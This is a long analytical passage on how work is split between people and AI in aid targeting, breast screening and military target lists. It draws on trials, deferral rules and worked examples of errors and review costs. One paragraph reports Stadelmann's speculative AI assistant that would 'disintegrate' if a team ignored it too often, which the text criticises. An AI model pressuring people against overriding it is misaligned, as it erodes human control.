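Incomplete data can still be better than the available alternatives. In 2022 Emily Aiken and colleagues evaluated an AI model that used mobile-phone records to choose recipients of cash aid in Togo. The model had no records for people without phones, but it wrongly excluded 4 to 21 per cent fewer people than the government's options for targeting aid by area would have. It wrongly excluded 9 to 35 per cent more than a full household register would have, but Togo had no such register.

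### What affected people can correct

Feedback from affected people can correct some errors, but there is little evidence that it finds the people missing from the data. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, people sent thousands of text messages asking for help, and volunteers mapped them. An early analysis found that messages tended to come from places with more damaged buildings. Patrick Ball and colleagues at the non-profit Benetech reanalysed the data in 2011 and found that the messages added little information about damage once they accounted for where buildings had stood before the earthquake. The messages may have been useful in other ways, since many asked for food, water or medical help, but people without a working phone couldn't send any.

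Complaints are better suited to correcting a record that already exists. A family can challenge an entry that describes its destroyed house as intact, if it knows about the entry and somebody can change it. Vinck and Pham warn that AI makes this harder. A system might combine survey answers, location data and safeguarding reports to give a household a risk level that affects its access to aid. The household may not know how the system produced the risk level or be able to contest it. Vinck and Pham present this as a possible case and don't measure how often it happens.

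Asking communities who needs help doesn't necessarily reduce errors. In an experiment in 640 Indonesian villages, published in 2012, Vivi Alatas and colleagues compared a formula based on household assets with rankings by residents. Judged by household spending, the formula misclassified about 30 per cent of households and the residents about 33 per cent. Using the formula to check the residents' rankings was no more accurate than using the rankings alone. But residents were more satisfied with their own rankings and complained less, partly because their idea of poverty wasn't limited to spending. The experiment did not take place in an emergency, and residents could rank only households they knew about.

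Vinck and Pham object that using a language model to simulate a community's answers denies people a say in decisions about them. Some organisations may be tempted to do this because it costs less than a consultation. It would also be a poor way to find people missing from existing data, because the model can draw only on its training data and the records the organisation supplies, which may leave out the same people.

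## Dividing the work between person and machine

A relief office with an AI damage map, a telephone and two analysts can divide the work in several ways. An analyst can start from the map and correct it, or call the villages first and look at the map afterwards. Or one analyst can work from the map while the other calls the villages, and they can compare answers at the end. The office will catch different errors with each arrangement, even though the map is equally accurate in all of them.

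The table shows the main ways a team can divide the work of finding civilian sites on a target list. A miss is a civilian site left on the list, and a false alarm is a valid target removed from it.

| Arrangement | Steps | Less likely | More likely | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine first | Software proposes an answer, and a person accepts or rejects it | The person overlooks something the software found | The person accepts a wrong answer | Little time per site |
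| Person first | A person records an answer, then sees the software's and may change their own | The person accepts wrong advice | The person rejects right advice | A full human review of every site |
| Two separate judgements | Neither sees the other's answer, and a third reviewer settles disagreements | An error that only one of them makes gets through | The team trusts a shared error because both agree | A full review of every site, plus a third review of each disagreement |
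| Machine as objector | A person decides, and software can send a cleared site back but can't clear one | Misses | False alarms | A full review of every site, plus a recheck of each objection |
| Deferral | Software decides some sites and passes the rest to a person | Errors on the sites it passes on | Confident machine errors that nobody sees | The least human time, but it needs past cases with known answers |

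### Who answers first

A person who sees the machine's answer first no longer makes an independent judgement. The most striking evidence of this danger is the mammogram experiment, in which wrong suggestions cut radiologists' accuracy to between 20 and 45 per cent. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) gives reasons not to treat those figures as typical. The researchers simulated the AI, making its first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong. Tools in clinical use have a much lower error rate. The experiment shows that AI advice can mislead radiologists, but not how often it does so in ordinary work.

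People can also make mistakes when the machine misses something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71 per cent without AI and 39 per cent with it, so the prompts roughly doubled their misses. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

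One possible remedy is to have the person answer first. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's answers with the image. The others had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's answers, and could then change it.

Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their provisional diagnoses. They also rated the AI less useful. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion, although disagreement is a good reason to ask. Answering first took no more time overall.

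Seeing the AI's answers at the start improved the radiologists' accuracy only slightly, even though the AI was more accurate than they were, because they followed its mistakes as well as its correct answers. The order mostly changed how much they relied on the AI and did little to help them tell good advice from bad. The images were unusually difficult because the researchers had favoured cases on which experts disagreed. An answer counted as correct if at least half of the experts had given it.

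Earlier experiments, mostly with members of the public, had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one in which answering first slightly improved predictions, another in which it reduced reliance on wrong advice, and a third that found no difference.

The person-first order still has an advantage that these accuracy figures don't measure, because it gives the organisation a record of what the person thought before seeing the machine's answer. If people seldom change their minds, someone else can compare the two answers and settle any disagreement.

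### Two separate judgements and a third reviewer

Breast screening in many European countries already works this way without AI. In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a consensus conference or arbitration may follow (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

The same method works well on the earlier list of 1,000 targets, 50 of them civilian. In that example, the reviewer misses 20 per cent of civilian sites and wrongly flags 5 per cent of valid targets, while the software misses 15 per cent and wrongly flags 10 per cent. If their errors are independent, the two disagree on average about 14.5 civilian sites and 133 valid ones, so a third reviewer sees about 148 sites.

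Suppose the third reviewer misses 10 per cent of the civilian sites and wrongly objects to 5 per cent of the valid ones. Of the 14.5 civilian sites in dispute, this reviewer misses about 1.5. The first reviewer and the software both missed another 1.5, so the team misses about 3. The third reviewer also wrongly objects to about 7 of the 133 disputed valid sites. The first reviewer and the software both objected to another 5 valid sites, so the team holds up about 11.

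| Arrangement | Civilian sites missed, of 50 | Valid sites held up, of 950 | Sites for the third reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either can object | 1.5 | 138 | 0 |
| Both must object | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Third reviewer, independent errors | 3 | 11 | 148 |
| Third reviewer, error correlation of 0.5 between the first two | 6 | 39 | 78 |
| Third reviewer, ten civilian sites wrongly recorded as military | 12 | 11 | 145 |

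Compared with letting either reviewer block a site, using a third reviewer results in 1.5 more misses but releases about 127 more valid sites. At half an hour per site, the extra work takes 74 hours. This review is feasible for a list that staff prepare over several weeks, but not for a Patriot crew with a minute to decide.

The last row shows the weakness of this arrangement. The reviewer and the software agree about the ten sites with wrong records, so the third reviewer never sees them. Even a perfect third reviewer would leave about 11 civilian sites on the list, because the remaining errors are all sites on which the reviewer and the software agreed.

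Breast screening has a similar problem. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that a recent AI model gave its highest risk score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening, but to only 44.5 per cent of interval cancers, which are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening.

Careless reading doesn't explain all of these cases. Radiologists in a Swiss programme re-examined the screening images of 119 interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in only 37 (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025, *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*). Having another radiologist check the images of the other 82 would probably have helped little. Finding those cancers would have required a different test or a later image.

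A headquarters can also look for shared errors by checking some of the agreed sites against a new source. If ten records are wrong, the reviewer and the software together clear about 823 sites, of which 11 are civilian. A checker who recognises 90 per cent of civilian sites from fresh images would have about a 70 per cent chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 100 of the cleared sites. Finding one would warn the headquarters that its records were unreliable, though it wouldn't fix the list.

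#### A test with radiologists

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, tested independent judgements in the screening of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and an AI system each read every mammogram without seeing the others' answers. If any of the three found something suspicious, two radiologists discussed the case with all the information available and decided whether to call the woman back for more tests. This let the researchers work out what different combinations of readers would have found.

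| Who reads first | Sent to discussion | Called back | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Replacing one radiologist with AI sent 21 per cent more cases to discussion, but slightly fewer women were called back. The discussion removed the additional false alarms, as the third reviewer does in the target-list example. Allegretto reports in *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening* that a Dutch-led study also found more cancers with one reader and AI than with two readers.

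But after the discussion, women whom the AI had flagged were less likely to be called back than those flagged in the usual way. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that the radiologists discounted concerns raised only by the AI because two colleagues had seen nothing wrong. In the target-list example, if the third reviewer missed 40 per cent of the civilian sites flagged only by the software, instead of 10 per cent, the team's total misses would rise from about 3 to between 5 and 6. Hiding who had objected until the third reviewer had decided could prevent this.

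The Stockholm study couldn't count cancers that all three readers missed, because only women called back for tests could receive a diagnosis. It can compare the combinations of readers, but it can't measure what share of all cancers any of them found.

### The machine as objector

In the last row of the Stockholm results, two radiologists do their usual work and AI serves as a check that can only send more cases to discussion. It found 19 cancers that neither radiologist had flagged, but increased the number of discussions by nearly 50 per cent.

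The reviewer first checks all 1,000 sites on the target list and clears about 912, including 10 that are civilian. The software then flags 99 of the cleared sites, and a second person with the third reviewer's error rates rechecks them. The team misses about 2 civilian sites and holds up 52 valid ones, while the reviewer alone would miss 10 and hold up 48.

This arrangement suits decisions in which a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Software can stop a strike until someone has checked the site, but can never approve one. In relief work, a similar rule would let software add villages to the list of places to phone but not remove any. After the Minab strike, Palantir reportedly added tools to Maven that flag inconsistent intelligence. These could work this way if staff had to resolve each flag before proceeding.

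The software can't directly cause a miss, because it can't clear a site. It can cause one indirectly if reviewers relax because they expect it to catch their mistakes, as the breast-screening readers in the eye-tracking study seem to have done. If reviewers finish before the software runs, a missing flag can't influence their judgment of a particular site, but they may still work less carefully.

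An AI objector is most useful when it finds what people overlook. *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (Ryseff, 2024) gives the example of hidden bombs. Poorly camouflaged bombs are the easiest to teach a model to recognise, but soldiers can already see them. A model that combines several sensors to find well-hidden bombs may detect fewer in total but help soldiers more.

Suppose one program finds 42 of the 50 civilian sites, but only 2 of the 10 that the reviewer misses. Another finds 12 of the 50, but 6 of them are among the reviewer's misses. If every objection leads to a correct recheck, the first program leaves 8 civilian sites on the list and the second leaves 4. A buyer who compared the programs' individual scores would choose the first, even though it leaves twice as many civilian sites on the list.

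### Deferral

Under a deferral rule, the machine decides some cases itself and passes the others to a person. The rule is to pass a case on when:

machine's expected loss > person's expected loss + cost of review

The expected loss is the harm that each possible error would cause, multiplied by the probability of that error. In an invented scoring system, leaving a civilian site on the target list counts as 20 points, holding up a valid target counts as 1 and a human review counts as 0.1. The software estimates a 2 per cent chance that a site is civilian. If it leaves the site on the list without review, the expected loss is 0.02 × 20, or 0.4 points. A reviewer with the usual error rates has an expected loss of 0.13 points, or 0.23 including the points for the review, so the software should pass the site to a reviewer.

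If the software gives another site only a 0.5 per cent chance of being civilian, its expected loss from clearing the site is 0.1 points. The reviewer's expected loss is 0.07 points, but the review itself adds 0.1, for a total of 0.17, so the software decides alone. With these figures, the software clears any site it rates as less than about 0.9 per cent likely to be civilian.

#### How a machine learns when to defer

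*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proposes a method in which the model has an extra output, alongside the ordinary categories, that means "pass to a person". To train the model, developers need past cases for which they know both the right answer and what a person decided. Training always rewards the model for choosing the right category, and if the person was right about that case, it also rewards the model for passing it on.

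If all errors are equally bad and human review carries no penalty, the best rule is to hand a case to the person whenever they are at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. Developers can add other penalties. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) assigns each expert a fixed penalty for being consulted plus a penalty for being wrong, so the model can also select which expert to ask.

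A simpler approach is to train the model alone, estimate how often the person is right, and use whichever judgment seems more reliable on each case. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can waste the model's limited capacity. Suppose reviewers are excellent at judging sites in towns, and the model can learn only simple patterns. A model trained to judge sites in both towns and villages may do badly on both. If developers train it together with the deferral rule, the system can send the town sites to the reviewers and use the model's capacity for the villages.

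#### When the machine is confidently wrong

A deferral rule can't correct for risks that the software underestimates. Suppose the software gives each building in a group in an unfamiliar region a 0.5 per cent chance of being civilian, when the true chance is 10 per cent. Clearing a building has a true expected loss of 2 points, compared with 0.55 for sending it to a reviewer, including the penalty for using one. The software should refer every building in the group, but it estimates the loss from clearing each one at only 0.1 points, so it refers none.

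The experimental target-recognition program that was 90 per cent confident but right only 25 per cent of the time would have had the same problem. Better calibration on old data won't necessarily help in a new war, because a model can be well calibrated in the places its training data came from and badly overconfident elsewhere.

The training data are also difficult to obtain. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) notes that studies of these methods generally assume developers already have the necessary answers and costs, or can get them without a budget limit. In targeting, a building's true use may never be known, and reviewers may change before developers have collected enough of their decisions for training.

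Some cases should therefore go to a person however confident the machine is. A headquarters could have a person review every site whose latest image is more than a year old, or every site in a region that the training data didn't cover. HASTE, the damage-mapping system, does something similar when it marks buildings under cloud as unknown.

### The MASAI trial

A more cautious version of deferral uses a machine to set how many people review each case, with a minimum of one. The best evidence for it comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of AI in Swedish breast screening. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) analyses 105,915 women from the trial.

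Half of the women had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. For the other half, AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which were about 7 per cent of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they saw the AI's marks on suspicious areas, available for scores of 8 and above, only after looking at the image themselves.

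| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women wrongly called back | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found later, between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening found 29 per cent more cancers in the AI group, with almost the same number of false alarms and 44 per cent fewer readings. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the figures for later cancers. These figures matter because a screening programme can look good by finding more small cancers while still missing the dangerous ones.

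The fall from 93 to 82 could be due to chance. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) put the rate in the AI group at 0.88 times that in the other group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). They had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more, and the result just met that standard.

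Screening found 80.5 per cent of known cancers in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the other. This difference may somewhat overstate the AI's benefit, because screening with AI found 76 more cancers but only 11 fewer were found afterwards. Some of the additional cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, and a few might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial didn't measure such overdiagnosis, or deaths from breast cancer.

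The radiologists had instructions to call back women in the highest 1 per cent of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they called back only 39 per cent of these women, so they weren't simply following the machine. They also knew which cases were high-risk, which Hernström and colleagues intended to make them more alert. People miss more when what they are looking for is rare, so sorting the images may have helped by creating a pile in which cancer was much more common.

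MASAI can't show which feature produced the improvement, because it tested the risk scores, the marks and the different numbers of readers together. It also doesn't demonstrate complementarity, since no group was screened by AI alone. Nor did it test independent double review, because the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, as Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in an earlier report on the trial, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*.

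#### What doesn't carry over to war and disaster

These are some of the best experiments on dividing work between people and AI, but the conditions were unusually favourable. In MASAI, the mammograms came from a single manufacturer's machines, and the AI kept the same settings. A battlefield model may have to work with new sensors in a new country, and a model that assesses building damage may have to judge types of building that were not in its training data.

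Even in a stable hospital, an AI threshold set on past data can perform differently than expected. Dembrower and colleagues used old images from Stockholm to set a threshold at which one radiologist and AI would find 2 per cent more cancers than two radiologists, but the increase was 4 per cent. That error happened to be welcome, but an error of similar size in the threshold for a target list could leave more schools on it.

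Doctors also learn whether they were right, because a biopsy usually settles a suspicious case and a cancer registry reveals many of the cancers that screening missed. An army often never learns who was in a building, and a relief organisation may not hear from a village it left off the list. A biopsy also provides a different kind of evidence from a mammogram. To get the same benefit, a targeting team has to follow up an objection with a new image or a call to someone who knows the place, because rereading the file isn't enough.

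Unlike tumours, enemies may also try to deceive the people looking for them. An enemy who learns that low scores receive less attention can try to make military sites look harmless, or make harmless ones look military to waste the reviewers' time. The trials therefore support the general idea of giving high-risk cases more attention and using people to remove the machine's false alarms, but their percentages should not be used as forecasts for a military headquarters.

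### Matching review to the stakes

Reviewers have reason to spend time on a case when the machine is uncertain, but also when an error would do great harm. Suppose they have 500 hours for 1,000 targets, 100 of them in towns and 900 in remote areas. Ten of the town sites are civilian and hold 100 people each, while 40 of the remote sites are civilian and hold five people each.

If the reviewers spend half an hour on every site and catch 60 per cent of the civilian ones, they leave 20 civilian sites on the list, with 480 people in them. If they instead spend two and a half hours on each town site, they catch 90 per cent of the civilian sites there, but they have only 17 minutes for each remote site, where they catch 45 per cent. This leaves 23 civilian sites on the list, three more than before, but with 210 people in them, less than half as many.

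Bellotti (2021), in *Helping Humans and Computers Fight Together*, recommends setting an "error budget", the number of errors an operation can tolerate over a given period. If a machine's error rate exceeds that limit, people shouldn't use it for the task. A relief agency might accept ten wrong entries in 100 when estimating how many tarpaulins to order, but ten wrong missile launches in 100, to use Bellotti's example, would be disastrous.

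An organisation may judge the stakes from the same record that contains the error. A school listed as a remote barracks, for example, looks low-stakes. Joint Staff rules have a similar weakness, because they reserve additional vetting for targets that the commander already considers risky. It is safer to judge the stakes by signs that don't depend on the label, such as the number of homes nearby, the size of the weapon and whether the decision can be reversed. Staff also need to check a random sample of the cases that look harmless.

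### Losing practice on easy cases

Most of these arrangements save time by taking easy cases away from people. Bellotti, whose company supplied AI software to national security agencies, objects that people learn to judge hard cases by doing many easy ones. People who worked in military surveillance told her team in interviews that senior analysts had all worked their way up from annotating images and entering data. If software takes over the junior work, the next generation of senior analysts will have to correct a machine without having learned the job it does.

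The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Sánchez found only one study that measured skill after people had used AI. It followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres as they searched the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI.

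That is a large drop in a short time among people who already had the skill. It may not all be due to AI, because the study didn't assign doctors at random and the patients may have differed between the two periods. The study also can't show whether the doctors would recover with practice, or how AI affects someone who is still learning.

An army has more reason than a hospital to worry about this, because an enemy may jam its communications or find a way to deceive its software. Analysts would then have to do the whole job when it was hardest. The random sample of agreed sites that can reveal shared errors could also give third reviewers regular practice on ordinary cases. They would judge 100 agreed sites along with the 148 disputed ones, without knowing which were which. At half an hour per site, the agreed sites would take another 50 hours, about two-thirds as long as the disputed ones.

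## Making human review effective

Practice helps reviewers little if they have nothing to check the machine's answer against. To catch an error, a reviewer needs evidence the machine hasn't used, time to consult it, some knowledge of how the system fails, and the authority to stop the decision. An error can get through if any one of these is missing. If a headquarters provides each in 80 per cent of cases, independently of the others, its reviewers have all four in only 41 per cent. The sensor operator over Kunduz had better coordinates, time and a sound understanding of his equipment, but nothing obliged his colleagues to stop when he raised doubts.

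### A separate source

A reviewer who reads only the file the machine read can check whether the machine's answer follows from the file, but not whether the file is accurate. Albergotti argues that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the Minab target unless they compared old satellite photographs with new ones. Stadelmann likewise argues that the person checking an AI system's answer must be able to verify it independently.

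In the earlier list of 1,000 targets, ten civilian sites have records that wrongly describe them as military. A reviewer who spent another hour on those records would find none of the ten, but if a public map shows seven of them as schools or clinics, a quick search of the map would reveal those seven. The search would also flag some valid targets, perhaps because somebody mapped a clinic at the wrong end of a street. A match should therefore lead to another check, not automatic removal. Automatic removal would also give an enemy who learned of it good reason to label barracks as schools.

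### Time to form a view

People need time to look before they receive advice and time to check it afterwards. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) had 17 people search for targets from a drone's viewpoint in virtual reality. A marker over each object was red if the AI classified the object as a target and blue if it didn't, and people had 2.5 seconds to answer. One version of the AI gave instant advice, while the other was slower but more accurate.

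People were right 87 per cent of the time with the fast AI and 90 per cent with the slow one when the advice was right, but only 50 and 61 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The slow AI was also more accurate, so the experiment can't separate the effects of speed and accuracy. Still, people followed the slow AI's mistakes less often, though one would expect them to follow a more accurate adviser more readily.

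The researchers also combined individuals' answers into simulated teams. When the AI's advice was wrong, teams of eight were right 74 per cent of the time with the fast AI and 100 per cent with the slow one. If eight people answered independently and each was right 61 per cent of the time, a simple majority vote would be right only about 73 per cent of the time. The perfect score is therefore probably partly due to how the researchers weighted answers by response time, and it is a poor guide to how a real team would perform.

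### Showing how sure the machine is

Displaying a model's confidence is meant to show reviewers where to spend their time, but it may not make their decisions more accurate. In 2020 Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy tested this with 72 people, who used a model's advice to guess from census details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. People followed the model more when its displayed confidence was high than when it was low, but their accuracy didn't improve. The cases that were hard for the model were also hard for them, so their own guesses were no better than the advice they rejected.

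Wording that expresses uncertainty can help people review an AI's answers when they know something useful about the subject. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions and answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect.

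Both methods depend on calibration. The experimental target-recognition program would have done more harm if it had displayed its confidence, which far exceeded its accuracy. Language models add another problem because readers infer confidence from style. Mark Steyvers and other colleagues reported in 2025 that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers, and that longer explanations made people more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence, people were better at judging whether the answers were correct.

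### Explanations

Explanations are meant to help reviewers notice when the AI's reasons are bad. A 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed the causes of breathing failure from patients' records and chest X-rays. Some of the AI's advice came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The explanations were coloured areas on the X-ray showing what had influenced the model. Without AI, clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time.

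| Advice | Change in clinicians' accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

The explanations should have revealed the model's bias, since some of the coloured areas were irrelevant to the diagnosis. But the explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points lost, and even that difference could be due to chance.

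An AI's explanations can also lead people to accept more of its wrong answers. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People were more likely to accept the AI's answer when it came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. In 2025 Kim and colleagues found the same with 308 people using a language model, but those people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave its sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

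Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues offered a reason for these mixed results in 2023. In five studies, 731 people had to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. They relied less on wrong advice when an explanation made checking the advice much easier than solving the maze unaided. The explanation helped less when checking still took a lot of work. Larger payments also reduced reliance on wrong advice, so people seem to weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

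That would explain why sources help, since a reader can open them. It also suggests that a targeting screen should show the date of the latest image and a link to it, which a reviewer can easily check. A well-written paragraph on why the building is probably a barracks is harder to check, and may persuade a tired reviewer that somebody has already done the analysis. This is an inference from experiments with mazes and medical questions, since nobody has published a comparable one with target files.

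### Making people think first

Some designs make reviewers reason before they see the AI's advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three of them in 2021 with 199 people, who had to replace an ingredient in a meal to cut its carbohydrates. One group had to answer before seeing the AI's answer, another saw it only if they clicked for it, and a third had to wait 30 seconds for it. Together, these designs reduced people's reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the advice with an explanation.

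A 30-second delay on each of 1,000 targets adds only a little over eight hours to the 500 hours needed to review each for half an hour. User dissatisfaction may be a bigger problem. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so an agency that chooses software by asking users what they like could remove the feature that protects them from overreliance. The benefit also went mainly to people who enjoy thinking hard. The veterinary experiment by Fogliato and colleagues is another reason for caution, because answering first mostly made people stick to their own answers, right or wrong.

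Requiring people to use a more elaborate method does not always make their judgments more accurate. Western intelligence services have long taught Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which an analyst lists the possible explanations and scores each piece of evidence against all of them. In 2018 David Mandel and colleagues tested it with 50 intelligence analysts, half of them newly trained in the method. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probability estimates were slightly less accurate than the other group's.

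A statistical correction worked much better. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61 per cent. The only extra time the correction takes from analysts is that several of them must judge the same case.

### Training people on the system's failures

Telling people that a system can fail seems to have less effect than letting them see it fail. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated industrial plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw the aid make wrong diagnoses during training, while the rest only heard that it could. Those who had seen it fail later checked more of the information they needed to verify its advice, though still not all of it.

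More general training leaves people vulnerable to AI errors. In a randomised trial published as a preprint in 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan advice from ChatGPT on six clinical cases. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases and scored about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for those given advice without errors. The errors therefore had a large effect even on trained doctors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show how much the training helped.

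At West Point, too, cadets' background in AI was not linked to whether they followed wrong advice. A good training programme would therefore show reviewers real failures of the system they will use, on the kinds of sites they will see. Such failures are hard to collect unless somebody has recorded them.

### Learning between person and system

Stadelmann argues that oversight alone isn't enough, because people with no real part in a decision get bored and approve things mechanically. He proposes "colearning", in which the machine learns from the person's corrections and the person learns from the machine's explanations. A European research project is developing the idea for operating critical networks. Stadelmann reports no test of it in combat and calls his military version speculative.

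When a system keeps learning, the cases it gets wrong keep changing. In 2019 Bansal and other colleagues showed that people learn which cases a model gets wrong and override it there. An update can make the model more accurate overall but introduce errors where people have learned to trust it, and the team can then do worse than before. An agency could reduce this risk by collecting corrections continuously but updating the model only at set times, testing each update and telling reviewers which errors have changed.

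People and AI models can also amplify each other's errors. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot reported in 2024 that people briefly shown a group of faces judged it sad rather than happy 53 per cent of the time. A model trained on their answers did so 65 per cent of the time, and new participants who worked with the model became more inclined to answer "sad" themselves. In targeting, if reviewers approve slightly too many military labels, a model trained on their decisions could approve even more, and working with it could then lead the reviewers to approve more too. When reviewers and models learn from each other, they therefore need some cases whose answers come from neither.

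### Authority to stop

A reviewer with good evidence against a decision may still let it through because stopping it carries a personal risk. The invented scoring system for deferral counted leaving a civilian site on the list as 20 points of harm and holding up a valid target as 1. With those scores, a reviewer should object whenever the chance that a site is civilian exceeds about 5 per cent. If superiors criticise every delay, so that a mistaken objection feels to the reviewer like 10 points, the reviewer will object only when that chance exceeds about 33 per cent, even though their skill at reading images has not changed.

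The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *AI & human-in-the-loop in the humanitarian sector*, a guide from May 2026, recommends giving each AI output to someone with the knowledge and authority to act on it. It also says organisations should make overriding easy, record every override and name a person accountable for each decision. The advice is sensible, but the guide cites no trials. Naming one accountable person could discourage overrides if that person is blamed only for overrides that turn out badly. Recording approvals that turn out badly too would help to balance the incentives.

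The same guide claims that checking a finding always takes less time than acting on a flawed one would waste. That can't be true of every entry on a list of tarpaulin deliveries, and an organisation that checked everything equally would have less time for the decisions that could leave a village without food.

Stadelmann's speculative version of colearning would make it harder for a team to override its AI. He imagines an AI assistant that belongs to a small combat team and might "disintegrate" if the team ignored it too often. He wants this threat to make the team take the assistant's ethical advice seriously, but the team could also lose the assistant by rejecting wrong advice about a building.

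### Records with a date and an owner

The reviewer's separate source is often a record in another office, so effective review depends heavily on how the organisation keeps its records. If 1 per cent of the buildings on a list change use each year, about 10 in 1,000 will have changed after a year, 49 after five years and 96 after ten. A reviewer who can see the age of an entry can therefore estimate the risk that it is out of date. The age is most useful when counted from the date somebody last observed the building. A "revalidated" stamp shows that somebody looked at the file, but it may not show whether they had new information.

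An entry's owner is responsible for acting on reported changes. Several reviewers passed over the Minab building after 2019 without changing its entry. If a named officer had been responsible for the entry, the analyst who noticed changes to the building would have had someone to tell, and that officer would have been at fault if the note went unanswered.

Linked databases might have brought the note to a planner automatically. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database. A more automated replacement for that database is years behind schedule. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. But linking databases can also spread a wrong label, and its copies can then be mistaken for confirmation. Each copied entry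 should therefore keep the name and date of its original source.

Software can't replace the people who maintain the records. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, said targeting had become a moribund career field over two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017, he said, he could barely find people to fill the posts.

### The Pentagon's civilian-harm plan

In August 2022, after a series of studies and investigations of civilian deaths, the Pentagon published a plan to make many of these checks routine. The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of the 2025 budget year. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the strategy called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and a deeper analysis of risks before an attack.

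In a report dated 13 May 2026, the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the department had made progress on the plan by February 2025 but had fully met none of its 11 objectives by the deadline. It rated seven objectives as mostly complete and four as partly complete in February 2025, although an appendix lists six and five. The standard for "mostly complete" was lenient. An action qualified if more than half of the responsible organisations had finished it or seemed likely to finish by the deadline, and an objective qualified if more than half of its actions qualified.

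Some of the failures came before any cuts. Offices struggled to hire qualified staff, and the steering committee didn't assign lead offices until December 2024, more than two years after the plan began. The committee's tracking tool relied on organisations to report their own progress, and an official told the inspectors that its data was incomplete and inaccurate.

In February 2025, officials proposed eliminating or greatly reducing parts of the programme. By April 2026 the defense secretary had not announced a decision, but much of the work had already stopped. The steering committee no longer met, staff left or moved to other jobs, and the Army stopped paying for a shared database of civilian-harm incidents. According to the Los Angeles Times, the cuts reduced the staff across several civilian-harm teams by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people.

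#### What the plan did about misidentification

One objective dealt directly with misidentified targets and bias. The Army reopened a school for red teams, which test a plan by arguing against it. It held the first course in autumn 2023 but later stopped funding the instructors. The Joint Special Operations Command created its own training on cognitive bias and required it in mission rehearsals.

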